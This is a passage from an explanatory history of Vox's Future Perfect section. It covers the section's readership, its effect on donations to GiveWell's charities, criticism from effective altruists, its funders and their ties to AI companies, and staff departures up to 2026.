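Wiblin also asked how public concern would reduce the risk, since it was not clear what worried voters would do about it. Piper replied that people who decide to work on AI safety may hear from friends and family that it sounds important, or like a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She thought these reactions affected career choices, and that Vox could make them more favorable by making its readers broadly familiar with the case for concern. She admitted that the effect was hard to measure and that she did not know how much further publicity could achieve. She wasn't sure, for example, that the public would gain much from articles on how the safety teams at OpenAI and MIRI differed.

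Piper heard from some people who were glad to have the article as a clear explanation to show others. The EA Handbook (2020), a collection of introductory readings on the EA Forum, included it in the chapter on AI. Readers were still following the link in July 2025, though some complained that Vox now asked for a subscription. Most of these readers had presumably come to the forum because they were already curious about effective altruism, so their interest is weak evidence of whether the article changed the minds of Vox's general readers or led anybody to go into AI safety.

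Piper's December article was about existential risk, although its examples came from systems already in use. Klein later thought existential risk got too large a share of AI coverage. By February 2019, Piper was also writing about self-driving cars and advances in what AI could do. In an article of predictions for 2019, written with Matthews, she put the chance of a big AI advance on a new kind of problem at 50%. Soon afterwards, Google's sister company DeepMind unveiled AlphaStar, which played the strategy game *StarCraft*, and she thought it counted as such an advance.

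Piper had reservations about the steady AI reporting that Klein wanted. She told Wiblin she was not sure that an AI department would do any good unless the outlet specifically hired people with a background in effective altruism. She worried that even excellent reporters struggle with a subject they have never covered. But reporters can have expertise in AI without belonging to the effective altruism movement, and those outside it might be quicker to notice subjects that it neglects, such as AI's effect on jobs.

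## How the founding plan fared: the first year and the years to 2026

Matthews marked Future Perfect's first anniversary, in October 2019, with a newsletter to readers. Piper talked about the first year at a conference for effective altruists. Both had reason to want the section to look like a success, and Piper gave only round numbers. But they were fairly open about what had gone badly.

### The first year's readers

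By then the section had three writers, who each seem to have written three or four articles a week. Piper estimated that about 10,000 people read almost everything they published. The popular articles reached many more people. One of hers, on the backlash against plant-based meat, reached 2.5 million in a few days.

The number of readers depended heavily on the subject. Plant-based meat did best and AI did "pretty well", but articles on global health and development rarely reached anyone beyond the 10,000 regular readers. Piper was surprised by how many people wanted to read about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. In her experience readers loved corrections, perhaps because corrections made them feel a little smug, although she had always heard that readers want the flashy study and ignore the correction.

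These numbers bear on Klein's idea of the newspaper as a bundle, in which popular sections support the rest. If one in a hundred of the people who saw the plant-based meat article had become regular readers, they would have outnumbered the existing regulars by more than two to one. The article was recent, and reading almost everything is a demanding standard for a regular reader, but the popular article seems to have done little to bring readers to the one on malaria.

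Piper also said that Barack Obama had recommended some of the section's articles and that senators often shared those about their own policies. A small audience can matter a lot if it includes policymakers, but a senator who shares an article about his own bill has not necessarily learned anything from it.

Matthews instead judged the year by whether the section had published articles that Vox otherwise wouldn't have. He listed pieces on microfinance, preventing suicides by pesticide and the closing of a charity called No Lean Season, all far outside the news cycle. He conceded that some might have appeared anyway but thought it unlikely. This is a fairer test of the founding plan than page views, since the grant was supposed to pay for articles that could not attract a large audience. But only people inside Vox could say what it would have published without the section.

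Matthews's main regret was that he had not written more about animal welfare. He explained that the subject offers few news updates, "just the steady slaughter of billions of animals every year." His colleagues had instead covered the Impossible and Beyond burgers, which were in the news all year. That brought animals into the section, but a reader can enjoy an article about a new burger without thinking about factory farms. Matthews wanted to look for other angles. He also wished he had learned more about politics and the economy in China and India, which he considered crucial to the future of poverty.

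Piper thought the section would do more good at twice the size. It was missing stories within its remit, and with more people it could have taken chances on stranger subjects and on reporting trips.

### The $250,000 for GiveWell's charities

Piper wrote in her launch post on the EA Forum, *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, that she hoped to introduce effective giving to Vox readers who would like the idea but hadn't heard of it. A year later she had some evidence from donors on GiveWell's website, who can say what led them to give. Those who mentioned Vox gave roughly $250,000 in 2018.

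Piper thought the true amount was probably much higher. Some donors leave the box empty, and others read GiveWell's recommendations but give directly to the charity, so GiveWell never asks them.

It is much less clear how much of the money was due to Future Perfect. The figure covers all of 2018, but the section opened in mid-October. Matthews had been writing about GiveWell for years, so a donor who named Vox may have had one of his old articles in mind. Piper pointed out that most people donate in November and December, after the launch. That supports her case somewhat, but people who give every December would have given in 2018 without the new section. Some of those who named Vox had probably also heard of GiveWell elsewhere. Piper herself said the section could not claim all the credit, and she expected the 2019 figures to be more decisive.

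The $250,000 in donations equals 66 cents for every dollar of the $380,000 that Nieman Lab reported Rockefeller gave, but this ratio understates the section's return because the grant covered 14 months and the section was open for only about two and a half months of 2018. If Vox spent the money evenly, those months cost Rockefeller about $68,000. The donations come to nearly four times that amount if Future Perfect caused all of them, and slightly less than it if Future Perfect caused only a quarter.

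Even a precise ratio would leave out most of what the section was for, because donations to GiveWell's charities don't measure the effects of its coverage of farm animals, pandemics or AI. Piper guessed that publicity for plant-based meat might lead diners to ask for it, which would lead more restaurants to stock it. She also thought some readers might join the effective altruism movement, or just get used to asking how well a charity works. She said she was very unsure of these effects and expected that at least some of them didn't exist.

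### Complaints from effective altruists

Some of the section's sharpest early critics were effective altruists. In December 2018, a member of the EA Forum posted a long attack on an opinion piece in which Matthews argued that people need not go out of their way to befriend political opponents. The critic had read roughly 25 Future Perfect articles and thought most were good, but believed this one did more harm than good.

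The critic accepted that such friendships take time and effort that people might spend better elsewhere, but objected that Matthews treated them mainly as a way to bring other people round to correct beliefs, and assumed that his own side held those beliefs. Someone who might be wrong about an important political question has good reason to listen to the other side, and effective altruists are supposed to take that possibility seriously. The critic also looked up a study that Matthews had cited as evidence that airing grievances makes people more moderate. By the critic's account, its participants set out their views carefully and then tried to restate each other's, which is closer to the friendly conversation Matthews was doubting than to an argument on Twitter.

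Other forum members worried about the movement's reputation. One complained that nearly every Vox article took an unnecessary swipe at conservatives, and cited the headline "Trump signed a good law this week. Yes, really." If Future Perfect published many articles like that, people might see effective altruism as a partisan cause. Others replied that Vox was a left-leaning site writing for left-leaning readers, that journalists often don't choose their own headlines, and that the article under that headline, about an HIV programme, was fine. The critic suggested that Vox run its political opinion pieces elsewhere on the site.

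Piper acknowledged in 2019 that people connected Vox with liberal politics because two well-known liberal pundits had founded it, though she said it was not officially ideological. She proposed having sections like Future Perfect at outlets with other political leanings, which would help the movement's image but would do nothing for a conservative reader of Vox. There is little sign that the opinion piece itself did much damage, and even its critic said that hardly anybody had shared it.

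In January 2019, the same critic listed articles that seemed to have little to do with finding the best ways to do good. One, on Kamala Harris's record as a prosecutor, classified her decisions as "progressive" or "tough on crime" but didn't cover which had made people's lives better. Another praised Cory Booker's plan for government savings accounts for children because it would narrow the racial wealth gap, with less attention to its effect on poverty in general. The critic thought Piper's articles were generally worth sharing, but that readers should check the others first.

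The critic had been hardest on an article by Matthews about whether it would be right to kill Hitler as a baby, then discovered that Vox had first published it in 2015 and was only rerunning it. They added a correction, said the article therefore mattered less, and changed their description of the whole list from "poor" to "flawed". A commenter pointed out that the critic had also been mistaken in accusing Matthews of giving up on judging actions whose distant effects nobody can predict. Matthews had written that foiling a nuclear terrorist plot is still right, because we know it would save millions of people in the near term. The critic later withdrew the assumption that Vox knowingly published biased work for money and political advantage, deciding that its staff were sincere and didn't notice their biases.

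Several commenters replied that Future Perfect had never promised to be an effective altruist publication. This is true and answers some of the complaints, but the Harris article is hard to defend even by the section's own standard, because Kamala Harris was not a neglected topic in January 2019.

The commenters disagreed more deeply about whether short, popular articles could convey the movement's ideas at all. One defended the Hitler article, arguing that a journalist has to start from what readers already care about. Matthews had used time travel and a conservative pundit to interest readers in an introduction to expected value, and he could hardly have included a history of the Nazi party as well. The commenter noted that effective altruists were seven times as likely as other Americans to have a doctorate, so the economists' blogs that had won them over would not persuade most people.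 Another replied that the number of people who call themselves effective altruists is a poor measure of success, because a garbled version of the ideas could increase it without doing any good.

Piper took this worry seriously in the case of AI. If articles like hers left readers blaming only careless tech companies, campaigners might use up the public's goodwill on rules that don't address the harder technical problem. The emails she had invited from effective altruists might catch an error, but they could not change what readers took away from skimming an article.

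### Money after Rockefeller

Piper said Rockefeller did not renew its grant because the section was a stretch for the foundation, not because it was "super unhappy" with the work. She did not speak for Rockefeller, but her explanation is plausible, given how differently the foundation had described the project. Other funders had already agreed to pay for another year of much the same work.

The EA Forum's page on Future Perfect lists the later major donors as hedge fund manager James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020–2021, and McClave's BEMC Foundation in 2021–2023. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends other charities. Because Future Perfect writes about animal welfare, this group's support raised a milder version of the problem that had made Piper wary of money from the movement's central organisations.

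The new money allowed the section to grow. It had four staff in November 2021, eight a month later and nine by August 2022, although some of the newcomers were probably on the one-year fellowships that Vox had advertised that summer. In April 2022 the section launched *Pandemic-Proof*, a series on preparing for the next pandemic.

McClave also invested in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. According to the EA Forum, he took part in its first two funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million. Future Perfect was therefore covering AI with money from someone who stood to gain if Anthropic did well. Matthews disclosed both the grants and the investment in a long 2023 article on Anthropic. He also quoted a computer scientist who thought that Anthropic and its rivals should stop building more powerful models.

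Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second of those rounds, and he too gave money to Future Perfect. He and his brother Gabe funded a reporting project planned for 2023. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got* put the grant at $200,000. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud the following month. Vox Media put the project on hold and said the section intended to give the remaining money to a restitution fund if anyone set one up.

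Vox's publisher has its own tie to the AI industry. Piper's 2024 article *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company* disclosed that Vox Media had signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI. The article was about what OpenAI would owe the charity that controlled it if it became an ordinary company. Piper reported that many experts thought the stake under discussion, worth at least $37 billion, was much too small. She also rejected Elon Musk's accusation that OpenAI's leaders had planned the whole thing as a swindle.

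Klein had said that a funder must accept coverage it dislikes, and these two articles suggest that Future Perfect's writers felt free to publish such coverage. Disclosure helps readers allow for a conflict of interest in a published article, but they can't learn from it whether an editor passed over a different article because of who was paying.

Klein's plan also assumed that foundations would pay only at the start, but the section still relied on donors five years after it opened. Future Perfect long outlasted Rockefeller's 14 months of support, apparently by finding new donors. Vox's advertising never covered the whole cost.

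### Who left, and what remained

Klein was the first of Future Perfect's founders to leave. TheWrap's *Vox Co-Founder Ezra Klein Exits to Become NY Times Columnist, Podcast Host* reported his move in November 2020, a week after Yglesias left to start a newsletter, as Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020) noted. Future Perfect lost its most senior supporter at Vox about two years after the launch but doubled in size the following year, so it evidently did not depend on him for long.

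Piper left in 2025. That August, Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* named her among the first staff writers at The Argument, a liberal magazine founded by Jerusalem Demsas, who had also worked at Vox. The Argument's *The Team* lists her subjects as AI, technology, science and politics.

Matthews followed that autumn. *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (Roush, 2025) reported in October that he was going to Open Philanthropy after 12 years at Vox. The grantmaker changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November, and Matthews arrived in December, according to *Dylan Matthews* (Coefficient Giving). He works on grants from its Abundance and Growth Fund. Abby Higgins, the other writer at the launch, had left the writing team by early 2019, so none of the original three remained.

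Just before Matthews started his new job, Vox repeated the founding question in its introduction to the 2025 Future Perfect 25, a list of people honoured by the section. For three years the list had named 50 people from across the section's subjects. Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director, wrote that it was time to go back to fundamentals, and the 2025 list focused on global health and development. Governments were cutting foreign aid, and the United States had gutted its aid agency, USAID. More than 14 million children had received no routine vaccines, and malaria had killed an estimated 597,000 people in 2023.

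Seven years on, the section had returned to the subject of Klein's joke, and to the one that had drawn the fewest readers in its first year. This supports the founding plan, because a section that chose subjects by traffic would have picked something else. But the aid cuts had also put global health in the news, so the list is weaker evidence that Future Perfect would have given malaria the same prominence in a year when nothing about it had changed.

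Walsh left in August 2026, also for Coefficient Giving, where he became a senior editor and writer. *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026) describes Future Perfect as a continuing section that covers "the policies, people, and forces" that could improve the future for everyone. This brief is much looser than the founding question because it doesn't require a subject to be especially important or neglected. In 2019 Piper had not wanted the section to take this grantmaker's money, but two of its leading journalists later went to work there within a year of each other. They had left Vox, so this didn't break her rule, but it shows how close the section and the movement's funders still were.

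### Whether anyone copied it

Klein hoped that Future Perfect would do well enough for rival outlets to imitate it. In 2019, Piper wished for similar sections in other countries and languages, a YouTube channel, and perhaps an independent publication written from an effective altruist point of view.

Future Perfect's clearest descendant is The Case for Growth, which by late 2025 was Vox's second section with outside funding. It covers subjects such as energy, housing and transport. Radio Free's *How Vox's New Silicon Valley-Funded Abundance Vertical Aligns With Silicon Valley* (2025) attacked it for sharing its funders' priorities, particularly for assuming that cheap, clean energy should help AI to expand. Shared priorities don't prove that anybody influenced the coverage, since funders naturally support journalists who already agree with them. Still, the new section is more exposed to this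 criticism than Future Perfect was, because its name already states a conclusion. Matthews and Klein began with a question about what matters most, which writers could answer in ways no funder expected.

It is hard to find a rival outlet that set out to copy Future Perfect. The Argument has one of Future Perfect's writers and covers some of the same subjects, but its stated purpose is to win people over to liberalism. Many outlets now report on AI every day, as Klein wanted, but ChatGPT's success was reason enough to do so without Vox's example.

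An editor at another site who studied Future Perfect's traffic would have seen good reasons to copy its coverage of plant-based meat and AI, but very little reason to write about malaria without a grant.
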